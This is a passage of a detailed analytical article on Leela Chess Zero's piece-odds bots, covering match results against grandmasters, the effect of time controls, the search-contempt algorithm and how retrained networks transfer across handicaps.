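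He also tied a bullet match against the queen-odds bot. This fits the bot's record at one minute per player with no added time. By late January 2025, Kaufman had counted 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses for the bot against players with Lichess bullet ratings over 3000, a score of 81%. Kaufman thought even the best players needed an extra second per move, or two minutes instead of one, to come out ahead.

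Nakamura completed the set around the end of June with 14 games at rook odds, again at 3'+2". He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference than it did. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the score as 9.5–4.5 to Lc0, with two wins and five draws for Nakamura, even though he had White in eight games.

Lc0 performed 338 points above Nakamura at knight odds and 130 above him at rook odds. Nakamura therefore gained about 200 points from having an extra rook instead of an extra knight, which matches Kaufman's estimate for classical chess. With so few games, the sampling error is around 130 points. The conditions also differed at rook odds, where Nakamura was favored by having White more often and Lc0 by having a newer graphics card.

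### What the clock is worth

Kaufman compared the Jerusalem result with the rook-odds bot's games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, most of which were played at 3'+2". From February 2025 the bot won 39 of these games, drew 11 and lost nine against an average rating of 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. He concluded that human play at rook odds is about 600 Elo better at 90'+30" than at 3'+2". The usual estimate for that gap is about 500, so he suggested that odds widen it.

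Lc0 played at roughly blitz speed in both sets of games, so nearly all the extra time went to the humans, and the comparison is a good test of its effect. The players are much less comparable, because nobody in Jerusalem was close to the top 50, and the bot's performance rating there rose with the strength of its opponents. It was 2417 against the titled players. Kaufman's totals imply that it was about 2210 against the untitled players, who averaged about 2017.

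He says this is because the bot will repeat moves when the opening has gone badly, and weaker players accept the draw while stronger ones play on. But the titled players drew five of their 17 games and the others only three of their 14, so early draws can't explain the difference here. Age might explain it, because twelve of the 17 were aged between 12 and 23, and the ratings of improving juniors lag behind their strength. The difference could also be due to chance, since its sampling error is almost 120 points.

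The gap between blitz and classical is 492 points, the usual estimate, when measured against the titled players alone. If those players were underrated too, the gap is smaller still. The players in Jerusalem also competed for prizes, while many of the blitz games were casual, which probably inflates the gap further. The comparison supports a very large effect of time but gives little support to the claim that odds enlarge that effect.

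*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, in *Psychological Science*, distinguishes fast recognition from slow search through moves and replies, and treats blitz as chess with much less time to search. A grandmaster's stored patterns come mostly from normal games, so they may fit positions at odds less well. In blitz he would then have little time to search and would recognise less.

Branislav Đošić raised a related doubt about Kaufman's suggestion that a knight-odds match with Nakamura would be balanced at 10'+5". This seemed to require Nakamura to be 338 points stronger at that speed than at 3'+2". Kaufman agreed that this was too much and estimated the gain from tripling the time at about 200 points. He added that Nakamura had resigned some games early because he only wanted another win, so 13–3 might be a fairer score. Nakamura would then be 255 points behind at 3'+2" and 55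 behind at 10'+5", where he could expect to score 42%.

The rule of 200 points per tripling can be tested, at least roughly, on other results. The table assumes games of 60 moves.

| Games | Change of clock | Time available | Gain by the rule | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen for knight, titled players | 3'+0" to 3'+1" | ×1.3 | 50 | over 100 |
| Knight, Benjamin | 10'+3" to 60'+30" | ×7 | 350 | about 450 |
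| Rook, top 50 and Jerusalem | 3'+2" to 90'+30" | ×24 | 580 | 490 to 590 |

Something besides the clock changed in every row. The titled players had gained experience by the time they switched to 3'+1", Benjamin may have been experimenting in his practice games, and the last row compares different people. Benjamin's results are the most useful because he was one player facing one network.

### The challenges of 2026

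In the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, according to Leela Chess Zero. An extra second per move adds more than a minute over a game of that length, much of it when a player without it would be about to run out of time. The bot often closed the position so that its opponent had to give back material to make progress. Many players then failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

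Xiong won the prize with a score of 20 to 14, after a losing score on his first day. He said earlier bullet games against the full queen-odds bot had helped him a lot. The runner-up, international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32 at the same time control. At 3'+1" the bot performed at about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, yet some players rated above that also lost to it.

Participants found draws fairly easy to get, because the bot usually repeated moves when it was far behind. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, posted three draws at rook odds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, all with White at 3'+2". He locked the position with his pawns and, in the two longer games, moved his king back and forth between g1 and h1 for dozens of moves. If he was still winning, the repetition was an error under perfect-play analysis and lost him half a point. But he had neither overlooked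 anything nor run out of time. A draw was a good result for him, though it would not have been for someone who needed a plus score to win a prize.

A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with both of Lc0's knights missing. Titled players had three minutes each with no added time, and the prize was for the first to reach a plus score with at least ten wins. Kaufman considered the handicap slightly larger than queen for knight, but here the bot had its own network. He expected someone of about Xiong's level to win. No result seems to have been published.

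Kaufman has estimated the rating a human needs for an even score at most of these handicaps. A reader quoted his March 2025 blitz estimates in a comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, and his classical estimates date from after Jerusalem.

| Handicap | Blitz, Lichess rating | 90'+30", FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3200 | 2600 |
| Rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| Rook, Lc0 has Black | 3000 | – |
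| Queen for knight | 2800 | – |
| Queen | 2550 | – |
| Queen, Lc0 has Black | 2400 | – |
| Two knights | – | 2000 |

The blitz figures are for 5'+3", but the queen-for-knight figure dates from 2026 and also covers 3'+2". Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131 in March 2025, so on these estimates nobody could expect to break even at knight odds. Lichess and FIDE ratings are not interchangeable. For example, Kaufman's 2550 for queen odds corresponds to a FIDE rating between 2300 and 2400. The figure for two knights is the least certain, since Lc0's performance rating over five games in Jerusalem was only 1743, and Kaufman raised it because three of the games were against 12- and 13-year-olds.

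### Same clock, different engine

New engines and networks have changed the results by hundreds of points, which would not happen if the score depended only on the human, the clock and the size of the lead.

The queen-odds bot improved the most. In early 2024, when it used an ordinary network with contempt, Leela Chess Zero put its strength at about 1800 on the Lichess rapid scale. A year later, Kaufman's break-even figures were 2550 with White and 2400 with Black, at a blitz time control only slightly faster than the quickest rapid games. Lichess rates rapid and blitz separately, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a difference of two seconds a move can't account for 600 points. At knight odds, the retrained network also did far better at 3'+2" against Liang than the ordinary network had against the similarly rated Navara.

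In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman credits a new network with a gain of about 100 Elo at two-knight odds and similar handicaps. The bot's earlier network was trained for queen odds.

One reader of the amateur's experiment, rated about 2100 on Lichess, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt but describes "getting crushed" by the queen-odds bot despite a far larger advantage. This is only an anecdote, but the human's strength is roughly the same in both cases, which is true of few of the matches.

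People who give up their own queen can also do much better than Stockfish did. According to other replies to the experiment, grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached about 2100 on Chess.com while deliberately losing his queen for a pawn in the opening of every game, and Nakamura reached 2500 in a similar series. Both are much weaker than Stockfish at normal chess. Short time controls helped them, and Hambleton got a pawn for his queen, but their opponents were far stronger than an amateur rated 1100.

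Kaufman tested the odds bots against human-like bots, so human fatigue and time pressure could not affect the results. The odds bots did far better than any normal engine. He expects them to have a smaller advantage against traditional engines too, because the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent. He says being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

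### Where the errors come from

A defender of the human-error view can accept all these results. A better odds bot still needs human mistakes to win, and it wins more often because its opponents make more of them. Suppose the engine in the toy calculation allows a simple endgame after 20 dangerous moves instead of 40. The player who slips on 2% of them then has a 67% chance of a clean game, the same as if he had halved his error rate over all 40. It is impossible to tell from the final score whether the engine allowed the endgame sooner or the player slipped less often.

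The Go program KataGo offers an example without humans or clocks. Its main developer explained in a reply to the LessWrong experiment that, in some training games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides have this information. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where the other is likely to make mistakes, and the side with less learns to prefer simple ones. Since the same network plays both sides, it also learns to avoid any particular trap that works too well. The weaker side's error rate in these games depends partly on which positions the stronger side steers toward.

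This reply is consistent with the claim that human errors decide the games, but not with the claim that the engine's moves hardly matter. An engine that can't make an objective mistake can still choose badly, as Kaissa did when it gave up its rook instead of moving its king. Kaufman told Brunetti that in a tournament he would probably play the king move without checking whether it allowed mate, because losing the rook would feel the same as resigning.

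Nobody has measured how many of the humans' errors the engine's play causes. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, complained that it is too easy to overlook things at blitz for the results to prove anything, and asked to see games that the bots had won without simple tactics. Kaufman had not sorted the games that way. He doubted that software could do it, since many games end in a simple tactic only because the player has already used most of his time under pressure. He accepted that a human who loses at full queen odds has usually made a fairly obvious blunder. He explained that most of the evidence comes from blitz because titled players rarely play long games for small prizes and cheating is harder to detect in long games.

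The engine must have less influence on the result as the human gets more time, because a player with enough time to find a winning move on every turn will win whatever the engine does. A month before Jerusalem, Blass guessed in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* that the limit against top humans at 90'+30" was between two pawns and a knight. He also expected humans who scored 50% to learn from the games and do better in a rematch. He reported that members of the Lc0 team think rook odds will eventually be possible. If Kaufman is right to rate the engine at 2600 when it gives knight odds, a player rated 2800 would now score about 76% against it. Only ten classical games are behind that estimate. Benjamin's eight suggested a lower rating, and the other two were engine wins in Jerusalem, one of them against a player rated 2081.

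## Does deeper search help a side that is already lost?

A human playing an odds bot does better with more time. Whether more time also helps the bot depends on why engines play lost positions badly, because the possible explanations imply different effects from a larger search.

If the bot's only problem were that its network misjudges unfamiliar positions, more search should raise its score. Search averages over later positions, many of which are easier to judge, which is how it corrected the network's error in Joshi's self-play game.

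If the trouble is the opponent the search assumes, more search should help at first and then hurt. PUCT gradually concentrates its visits on the best reply, so the opponent inside the tree gets stronger as the search continues. When someone asked on a chess programming forum whether Lc0's search relies on weak play by the opponent, Shawn answered in *Search Question* that it assumes perfect play. That fairly describes a long search, but in a short one the weaker replies still make up a good part of the average.

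Under a strict version of the human-error view, the size of the search should hardly matter, because an engine in a lost position has no objective mistakes to avoid.

### Node limits before search-contempt

The Lc0 team saw the decline in its odds bots. Until February 2025 the bots used PUCT, and searching more nodes improved their play only up to a limit that depended on the handicap. The table shows the limits Joshi gives, next to Kaufman's estimates of the human rating needed for an even score at blitz.

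| Handicap | Node limit per move | Even-score rating (Lichess blitz) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 20,000 | 3200 |
| Rook | 10,000 | 3050 |
| Queen | 800 | 2550 |

For queen odds, amjshl, in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, gives 1,000 instead of 800. (This is Joshi's own name on GitHub, where he published his code.)

The limit falls as the handicap grows, as the assumed-opponent view predicts, because a bot without its queen plays even games only against much weaker players. From knight to rook odds, the limit halves and the opponent's rating drops by 150. From rook to queen odds, the limit halves three to four times and the rating drops by 500, or about 140 per halving. The two rates are surprisingly close, but with only two steps and such round figures, this may be luck.

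If unfamiliar positions were the explanation, we would expect the opposite order. A missing queen changes the game more than a missing knight, so the network's evaluations should need more correction at queen odds. However, the bots by then had networks trained for their own handicaps, which weakens this argument.

Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, explains that with too many nodes Lc0 found too many good moves for the side receiving the odds. A node limit prevents this, but it also stops Lc0 from calculating its own moves any further. The bots needed to assume a weak opponent in the search while still playing strongly themselves, but PUCT controlled both with a single number.

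### How search-contempt works

Search-contempt sets a separate limit for the opponent's side of the tree. Joshi counts the depth $d_s$ of each position $s$ from the current one, so the engine moves at even depths and the opponent at odd depths. The search then follows three rules.

1. At the engine's positions, it always uses PUCT.
2. At the opponent's positions, it uses PUCT until the position has had $N_{scl}$ visits.
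3. It then records how many of those visits went to each reply, and picks every later reply at random in those proportions.

The record for reply $a$ is

$$N_{scl}(s,a) = N(s,a) \quad \text{when} \quad \sum_b N(s,b) = N_{scl}$$

and the chance that a later visit follows that reply is

$$P_{mcts}(s,a) = \frac{N_{scl}(s,a)}{N_{scl}} \quad \text{if } d_s \text{ is odd and } \sum_b N(s,b) > N_{scl}$$

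Otherwise, the search follows the move with the highest PUCT value. If the limit is infinite, the second formula never applies and the search is ordinary PUCT. The default in Joshi's code is a billion, which has the same effect.

Joshi calls the random stage Thompson sampling, although its probabilities stay fixed however badly a reply turns out for the opponent. Standard Thompson sampling updates its probabilities as results come in.

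Each of the opponent's positions freezes separately, so one deep in the tree with only a few visits still uses PUCT. The engine's positions never freeze, so the search keeps looking for the best way to exploit a bad reply by the opponent and the best defence against a good one. WDL contempt addresses the other part of the problem by adjusting the evaluations, and it does not change how replies are chosen.

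Suppose, in a constructed example, that White is losing and has two moves. A quiet move is worth −0.6. A trap is worth −0.9 if Black finds the refutation and +0.5 if Black misses it. The visit limit is 5, and by the time the search reaches it, two visits have gone to the refutation and three to a reply that misses it. From then on the search picks the refutation 40% of the time, and the trap averages

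$$0.4 \times (-0.9) + 0.6 \times 0.5 = -0.06$$

This is well above −0.6, so White plays the trap. The next table uses invented visit counts to show how PUCT might treat the same trap.

| Visits to the trap | Refutation | Other reply | PUCT average | Search-contempt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | −0.48 | about −0.06 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | −0.76 | about −0.06 |
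| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | −0.87 | about −0.06 |

Somewhere between 20 and 100 visits, the PUCT average drops below −0.6 and White switches to the quiet move. White would also have played the trap if PUCT had stopped at 20 visits, which is why node limits worked. But such a short search would give White little analysis of how to continue if Black made a mistake.

The trap is the better choice if humans of the opponent's strength miss the refutation more than about 21% of the time. The frozen 60% comes from the network's policy for Black and a handful of evaluations, not from a measurement of how often humans miss it, so it is only as realistic as that policy and those evaluations. The odds networks learned Black's moves from human-like play, so their early visits should be a better guide than an ordinary network's. Lucario6607 explains in Kaufman's thread on the first million games that the freeze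 then keeps the search from improving on those replies.

Amjshl suggests treating the limit as the number of nodes the opponent searches, with higher values for stronger players, and recommends 28 for queen odds. This is only a rough comparison, because a person who looks at 28 positions doesn't then choose among the replies at random.

### The queen-odds test

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds by playing each against the same fixed opponent. The last column shows the gap between them in Elo, calculated by treating each win percentage as an average score.

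| Nodes per move | PUCT | Search-contempt | Gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% | 110 |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% | 160 |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% | 450 |

PUCT improved up to 800 nodes, but at 20,000 nodes it played about 80 Elo worse than at 800, losing most of the gain. Search-contempt kept improving, and at 20,000 nodes it won more than three times as often as PUCT.

The paper doesn't identify the opponent in this test or report the visit limit, the number of games or any error bars. It also doesn't state whether a draw counts as half a win. Joshi states that his experiments in normal chess had 100 games per setting, but the queen-odds percentages can't all come from 100 games, which would give only whole and half percentages. Assuming ordinary rounding, a result of 23.43% requires at least 143 games, whichever way draws count.

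If every setting had 143 games, PUCT's fall from 35.25% to 25.40% would be about 1.8 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the table is only moderate evidence of a decline. The team's earlier finding that extra nodes made its bots worse at three handicaps strengthens the case. The difference between the two searches at 20,000 nodes is more than ten standard errors, which is far too large for chance to explain.

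That difference is the most informative result in the test. Both searches examined 20,000 nodes a move and presumably used the same network, so they differed only in how they chose the opponent's replies. Changing that method raised the score from 25% to 82%. Assuming that the opponent would always find the best reply must therefore have made the PUCT version play much worse. The engine's own choices clearly matter, contrary to the strict human-error view.

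Misjudged positions could still have contributed to PUCT's decline. When a search compares thousands of positions, it tends to pick out the ones the network gets most wrong. At Black's turns, PUCT concentrates its visits on the positions that look worst for White, including some that look bad only because the network has misjudged them. Freezing the replies also limits this effect. The same selection happens at White's turns, where it should make a long search overestimate White's chances. But search-contempt kept improving, so the effect on that side can't have been large.

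Repeating the test against opponents of different strengths would help separate the two causes. If PUCT declines because it assumes better replies than its opponent will play, its best node count should rise as the opponent gets stronger. If it declines because of misjudged positions, the best node count should stay about the same. The old node limits for knight, rook and queen odds fit the first prediction, but the network and the starting position changed along with the opponent.

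The test can't show how much search corrects an ordinary network's evaluations. Joshi's instructions for queen odds call for the specialised queen-odds network, and if he used it here, it had already trained on thousands of games without a queen. Some of PUCT's improvement between 100 and 800 nodes may come from such corrections, but searches this short also miss simple tactics, and any engine plays better when it finds them.

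### The gain against humans

The team put search-contempt on its four main bots on 27 February 2025. Kaufman announced that tests against other bots showed a substantial improvement at every handicap, and that the first results against people were promising but too few to judge. He was curious how the same players would do against the old and new versions, which would be the cleanest comparison, but nobody seems to have published one.

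In an April paper, Joshi puts the gain at about 150 Elo against humans online. Joshi gave a range of 100 to 200 in an earlier draft. Neither version includes the number of games or who played them, so 150 is best treated as the developers' estimate.

The estimate is close to the 160-point gap in the queen-odds test at 800 nodes, but much smaller than the gap of about 365 points between PUCT at its best and search-contempt at 20,000 nodes. The bots may have had fewer nodes per move than that because they were playing dozens of people on shared hardware. The fixed opponent may also have made mistakes that suited search-contempt unusually well, whereas regular human opponents learn which traps to expect.

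Results against top players don't isolate the gain either. In late April 2025, Kaufman counted about 180 blitz games at knight odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, who drew roughly 15% and won none. But his list included Caruana and Liang, who had both played the bot before the upgrade, so the total probably mixes the two versions. Benjamin's classical win came before the upgrade, while the slow games in Jerusalem came after it, at a different handicap and against weaker players.

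Under the old search, a faster graphics card let the bots reach their node limit sooner but did not make them search past it. That had changed by the time Kaufman explained Nakamura's loss at rook odds in the summer of 2025, so he could list the bot's new hardware as one of the factors.

### Blunders from a low visit limit

Modelling a weaker opponent in the search tree also made the bots prone to blunders. In April 2025 a regular opponent of the queen-odds bot reported that it sometimes made a one-move blunder, occasionally straight out of the opening, and soon had a lost position. He suspected that too many people were sharing the hardware. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, replied that this had mattered when people played six or seven thousand games a day, but that demand had since fallen by at least half.

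He thought the blunders probably came from the visit limit, which was 40 at queen odds. The team had estimated that 40 visits matched an opponent who would give the bot an even game. Raising the limit would make the bot more careful, but a bot without its queen needs its opponent to make mistakes, so its search has to assume fairly weak play.

It may seem odd that 40 visits are too few to notice a one-move blunder. They are usually enough to find the refutation, but the frozen record also keeps the visits that PUCT spent on other replies. Suppose White leaves a bishop where Black can simply take it, and 30 of the 40 visits go to the capture. The other ten were exploration, yet the search now assumes that Black will overlook the capture a quarter of the time. With the values from the trap example, the blunder averages

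$$0.75 \times (-0.9) + 0.25 \times 0.5 = -0.55$$

and White prefers it to the quiet move at −0.6. A master might actually miss the capture once in a hundred games, which would make the move worth about −0.89.

The same limit made the bot allow forced mates. In the same thread, M ANSARI noticed this in his own games, often with many pieces still on the board. He wondered whether the bot had too little time to search or had learned that people miss such mates when they are short of time. Kaufman answered that search-contempt was the usual cause, because the bot expects a human to find only what Lc0 would find in 40 nodes.

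Allowing a mate is not necessarily a mistake for a side that is already losing. Kaufman pointed out that a lost position has no "strongest" move, and Whittington replied that any engine with a limited search and an evaluation function still ranks the moves. It does, but the ranking depends on the engine's assumptions about the opponent's replies, and the two searches make different ones.

Joshi's experiments with normal chess give some idea of how much a visit limit hurts play when the opponent is not weak. He had Lc0 play itself in sets of 100 games, at 1,000 nodes a move and with the same visit limit for both sides. Under PUCT, about one game in twenty was decisive. With a limit of 5, at least half were, because both sides kept choosing moves that only work against a weaker player. The share of decisive games began to rise once the limit fell below about 50. The recommended 28 and the bot's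 40 are both just under that threshold, although it may be different in odds games.

Not every blunder had such a clear cause. Restrepo (2025) posted two one-minute games to the same thread in August 2025. In both, the queen-odds bot, playing Black, gave away a bishop for almost nothing. It played 17...Bg7 in one game, into the path of a rook, and 9...Bc5 in the other, where a pawn could take the bishop. Kaufman called such moves inexplicable and rare. He didn't know whether they came from a bug in search-contempt, another bug or a flaw in the network. The team could seldom reproduce them, and because it chose networks and settings by their overall scores, its tests would not detect a fault that appeared in one game in a thousand.

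The queen-odds network had trained only as White. A survey of games at 3'+2" in March and April found that players needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to score evenly against the bot when it had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. Some of the poor moves that players blamed on the search may therefore have been due to the network playing Black, which it had not trained to do.

### Splitting the search

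By December 2025 the team had changed the search again. The newer version, which Lucario6607 helped develop, uses part of the node budget for ordinary PUCT at the opponent's positions and the rest for sampling from the frozen record. The PUCT visits are meant to catch most of the blunders that a low limit causes. The share of sampling increases as the search goes on.

The two constructed examples show why mixing sampling with PUCT can help. The calculation assumes that all the PUCT visits go to Black's best reply and that the engine takes a simple average over all visits. The trap averages −0.06 under sampling and scores higher than the quiet move if sampling makes up more than 36% of the visits. Leaving the bishop hanging averages −0.55 and needs more than 86%. With an even split, White would still set the trap but would no longer leave the bishop to be taken. The real formula is probably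 more complicated, and a fixed share could not separate every good trap from every blunder.

According to Leela Chess Zero, another change makes the bots search more once the position is no longer objectively lost. Kaufman suggested varying the maximum number of nodes, and another volunteer, known as Borg, wrote the code. Searching more at that point makes sense because assuming the opponent will find the best reply does much less harm in a level game than in a lost one. The team also hoped for a similar gain from adjusting the search-contempt settings.

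The bots search less in lost positions, which doesn't fit easily with Joshi's claim that, at a fixed visit limit, more nodes always make search-contempt stronger. If that claim is right, the bots should search as much as they can in lost positions too. They may search less to save computing power. In March 2026 one of Kaufman's graphics cards could be running 22 games at once. Leela Chess Zero reports that the queen-for-knight bot generally took between one and two seconds a move on an older card running up to eight games.

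But Lucario6607 also says the current search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks, which he would like to improve. This suggests the old decline is not fully gone, at least in the version that mixes in PUCT. Joshi's test stopped at 20,000 nodes and used the original method, so his rising scores and Lucario6607's observation could both be right.

Part of the difficulty may be that both players share one tree. The opponent's early visits draw on evaluations from the whole search, including some from far deeper than a human would look. Lucario6607 suggests borrowing from a program that researchers built to play against KataGo. At each of the opponent's positions, a human-like network would run a separate small search, without access to anything the main search had found. This would model a human player more faithfully, but it would take a lot of computation. If each small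 search took 40 evaluations, a total of 20,000 would cover only 500 of the opponent's positions and leave none for the bot's own moves.

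## What retraining taught the networks and where they still fail

A separate human-like search at each of the opponent's positions would take a lot of computation, but the odds networks already contain some information about human play from their training games. It is unclear how much of the gain from retraining came from the human-like opponents in those games and how much from the odds positions. Some clues come from using the networks at handicaps they did not train for, with the other colour, and in normal chess, and from people who have found ways to beat the bots.

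### Signs of both in the networks

The queen-odds network shows most clearly that training taught the networks something about their opponents. Noah, who trained it, warns that it evaluates the queen-odds starting position as completely equal. That evaluation is badly wrong against a strong opponent, because White is a queen down for nothing. It makes sense only as a prediction of results against much weaker opponents, like those in the training games. If the same positions had come from games between two strong players, the network would have learned that White loses.

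Training makes the bot stronger only where the opponent's mistakes change the bot's ranking of moves. Adding the same amount to every evaluation would leave that ranking unchanged, so higher values alone don't make it stronger.

The developers also found that the retrained bots no longer needed contempt. This suggests that the network had learned to allow for human errors, but there are two other possible explanations. First, contempt also spreads out evaluations bunched near −1, and a network that rates the starting position as roughly even has little bunching to correct. Second, the new network may have learned to copy the moves that contempt had selected, without learning where people go wrong. According to Marcogio9, the first training games were between the old bot, with contempt turned on, and an engine that imitated strong human play.

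Better play with several pieces missing seems to be evidence that retraining taught the networks about unusual positions, because those starts are the least like normal chess. But when Leela Chess Zero's developers announced the bot for these handicaps, they credited only two specialised networks, one for knight odds and one for queen odds. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bot's games, pointed out that most of its handicaps therefore required the network to generalise. For example, it had never trained on games that started with both bishops missing. It could have improved at such handicaps by learning something general about missing pieces, or by learning about human mistakes, which happen at every handicap.

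### Which network suits which handicap

In July 2025, Kaufman announced a network that Lucario6607 and naca fox had trained at rook odds. It was no better at rook odds than the existing knight-and-rook network, but it beat the queen-odds network at most handicaps where several pieces were missing and White still had a queen. The table shows which of the two kinds of network the bots used. The handicap sizes are Naphthalin's, with queen for knight calculated as the difference between the two pieces.

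| Handicap | Size | White has its queen | Network trained at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 6.0 | Yes | Rook odds |
| Queen for knight (2026) | 6.0 | No | Rook odds |
| Two bishops | 7.0 | Yes | Rook odds |
| Rook and knight | 7.6 | Yes | Rook odds |
| Queen | 9.0 | No | Queen odds |
| Two rooks | 9.2 | Yes | Rook odds |
| Two bishops and a knight | 10.0 | Yes | Rook odds |
| All four knights and bishops | 13.0 | Yes | Queen odds |

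Retraining seems to have taught the networks how to play particular kinds of positions, not only how weak an opponent to expect. At two-rook odds, the rook-odds network did better than the queen-odds network, probably because it had trained with a queen on the board. If the networks had learned only how weak an opponent to expect, the queen-odds network should have done better, because two-rook odds and queen odds are almost the same size and an even game requires an opponent of roughly the same strength at both.

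In two cases, however, the size of the handicap, and with it the strength of a suitable opponent, predicts the bot's choice of network better than which pieces are missing. At queen for knight, the bot used the rook-odds network even though White has no queen. When White played without its knights and bishops but kept its queen, the bot used the queen-odds network.

Both kinds of similarity therefore seem to matter, but the comparison is imperfect because the rook-odds network was newer and may have trained on more games. Kaufman also measured its gain of about 100 Elo against human-like bots, and found that the gain was somewhat larger at the smaller handicaps.

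The networks transfer well between handicaps. Soon after the upgrade, the bot had won 19 games, drawn three and lost none when giving two minor pieces (usually both knights) to players rated around 2400 or higher on Lichess. It scored 93% in these games, which were played at time controls from 2'+1" to 10'+5".

Queen for knight is an even better example, because its bot has never had a network of its own. In early 2024, when the bot used an ordinary network with contempt, the developers estimated its strength at 2250 on the Lichess rapid scale. Two years later, using the rook-odds network, it had a fair blitz rating of about 2800, according to Leela Chess Zero. Search-contempt and a better opening book account for part of the difference, and the two ratings are on different scales. But if retraining had only taught the network specific openings, it would be hard to explain a gain of several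 hundred points at a handicap it hadn't trained on.

A network trained for a handicap is not always the harder opponent. International master Kacper Drozdowski scored only around 30% at queen for knight, where the bot had no network of its own, at 3'+1". At the same speed, he convincingly beat it in test games at two-knight odds, where it did have one. Kaufman considers two knights slightly the larger handicap, so that difference may explain the result more than the networks do.

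### An experiment to separate the causes

Measuring the two causes would require four networks that differ only in the starting positions and opponents of their training games.

| Training games start with | Equally strong opponent | Human-like opponent |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces | Ordinary network | Only the opponents change |
| A piece missing | Only the positions change | Odds network |

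All four networks would then play grandmasters at knight odds with the same search. Suppose the ordinary network performed at 2400, the network with new opponents at 2550, the one with new positions at 2500 and the odds network, which has both, at 2850. Each change alone would add 150 or 100 points, and the other 200 points of the odds network's 450-point gain would appear only when both were made. The whole gain could not then be attributed to either change alone.

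The lower left cell is difficult because White would lose almost every game. One way around this is to use fairly weak human-like networks on both sides. A knight is worth far fewer Elo points among weak players, so White would win more often, even with equally strong sides. That training would include human mistakes, but comparing it with the odds network would still show how much the gap in strength contributes.

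In Kaufman's and Lucario6607's accounts of the odds training, the opponent is always a human-like network. Noah has published the settings and training data for two versions of the queen-odds network, so someone outside the team could repeat that training and change only the opponent.

### Playing Black

The odds networks trained only as White, and the developers' SwapColors option reverses the colours when the bot has Black. The reversed positions still differ from those in training because the human moves first. If the human opens with e4, the network receives a position in which Black has a pawn on e5, White has not moved anything, and it is White's turn, which almost never happens in a game that White begins.

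In April 2025, Kaufman told M ANSARI that colour was "a major issue" for the queen-odds bot for this reason. He then cited a survey in which the bot's strength with White and with Black differed by 160 points. But there was a similar difference before the team had trained any odds networks. In February 2024, the Leela Chess Zero team expected the rook-odds bot to perform 150 points better with White than with Black, and the bot then used an ordinary network, which had learned to play both colours.

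Most of the difference probably comes from the first move. When the bot plays Black, the human moves first and can use the extra time to develop or exchange pieces. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated the difference at only 50 points for rook odds, again with a network that had trained only as White. White-only training therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the bots much as Black, although it might still explain some of the rare moves that give away a piece.

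### Normal chess and stronger opponents

Noah also warns that the queen-odds network is unlikely to work as intended for playing normal chess or analysing normal positions. If the network evaluates the queen-odds start as level, it should evaluate White with a queen as winning easily, so almost any sensible move from the normal starting position would have a value close to +1. The differences between moves would then be too small to guide the search well, which is the same problem ordinary networks have at queen odds.

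The network would have a second problem playing Black in a normal game, because its policy for Black predicts what a person would play and the search would start from those moves. Noah's warning does not include match results, so how much weaker the network would play is unknown.

An engine can also lose strength in normal chess without retraining. *LeelaKnightOdds* (Kaufman and Picado, 2023) discusses the first results of the contempt bot, which used an ordinary network. Most of its losses were to full-strength Stockfish with an extra knight. In some games against Stockfish, Stockfish's operator deliberately gave back the extra piece in the opening, and the results were mixed. Kaufman thought that with so much contempt, Lc0 could not expect to hold its own against Stockfish even from a roughly balanced position.

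Contempt and retraining both make the engine choose moves that are good against an opponent who errs, which is a drawback against Stockfish because it errs much less than a person. If an odds network does poorly against Stockfish in normal chess, it may have become worse at playing normal positions, or it may just be choosing moves suited to a more error-prone opponent. Testing it against both people and Stockfish from the same normal starting position would help show which.

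### Fischer Random starts

In Fischer Random chess, also called Chess960, the back-rank pieces start in one of 960 arrangements, so players can't rely on opening theory. Naphthalin runs LeelaPieceOddsFRC, an odds bot for this variant that Johnsp and Tiiber have worked on. Kaufman mentions the bot but gives no results.

Ordinary versions of Lc0 have done well from shuffled starting positions with full material. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Lc0 as runner-up to Stockfish in four Fischer Random events of the Top Chess Engine Championship between 2020 and 2023. Stockfish won the first final with eight wins and 42 draws. Lc0 won between nine and 13 of the 50 games in each of the other three. These scores put Lc0 only about 20 to 55 Elo behind Stockfish.

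How far this counts as transfer depends on whether Lc0 used networks that had trained on shuffled starts, and Chessdom's list does not include that information. In the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, one user reported good results at Chess960 with Allie, another engine, using a standard Lc0 network, but guessed that a network trained for Chess960 would be 100 to 150 Elo stronger. If that guess is roughly right, an unfamiliar starting position weakens a network but leaves it most of its strength, as long as neither side is missing material.

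Fischer Random odds games would be a good test of what the odds networks have learned. A bot that relied on its opening book, or on openings from its training games, should become much weaker, while one that had learned general lessons about missing pieces and human errors should keep most of its strength. The human would lose familiar openings too, so it would be fairest to compare an odds network with an ordinary one in the same shuffled positions.

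### A gambit from Morphy's time

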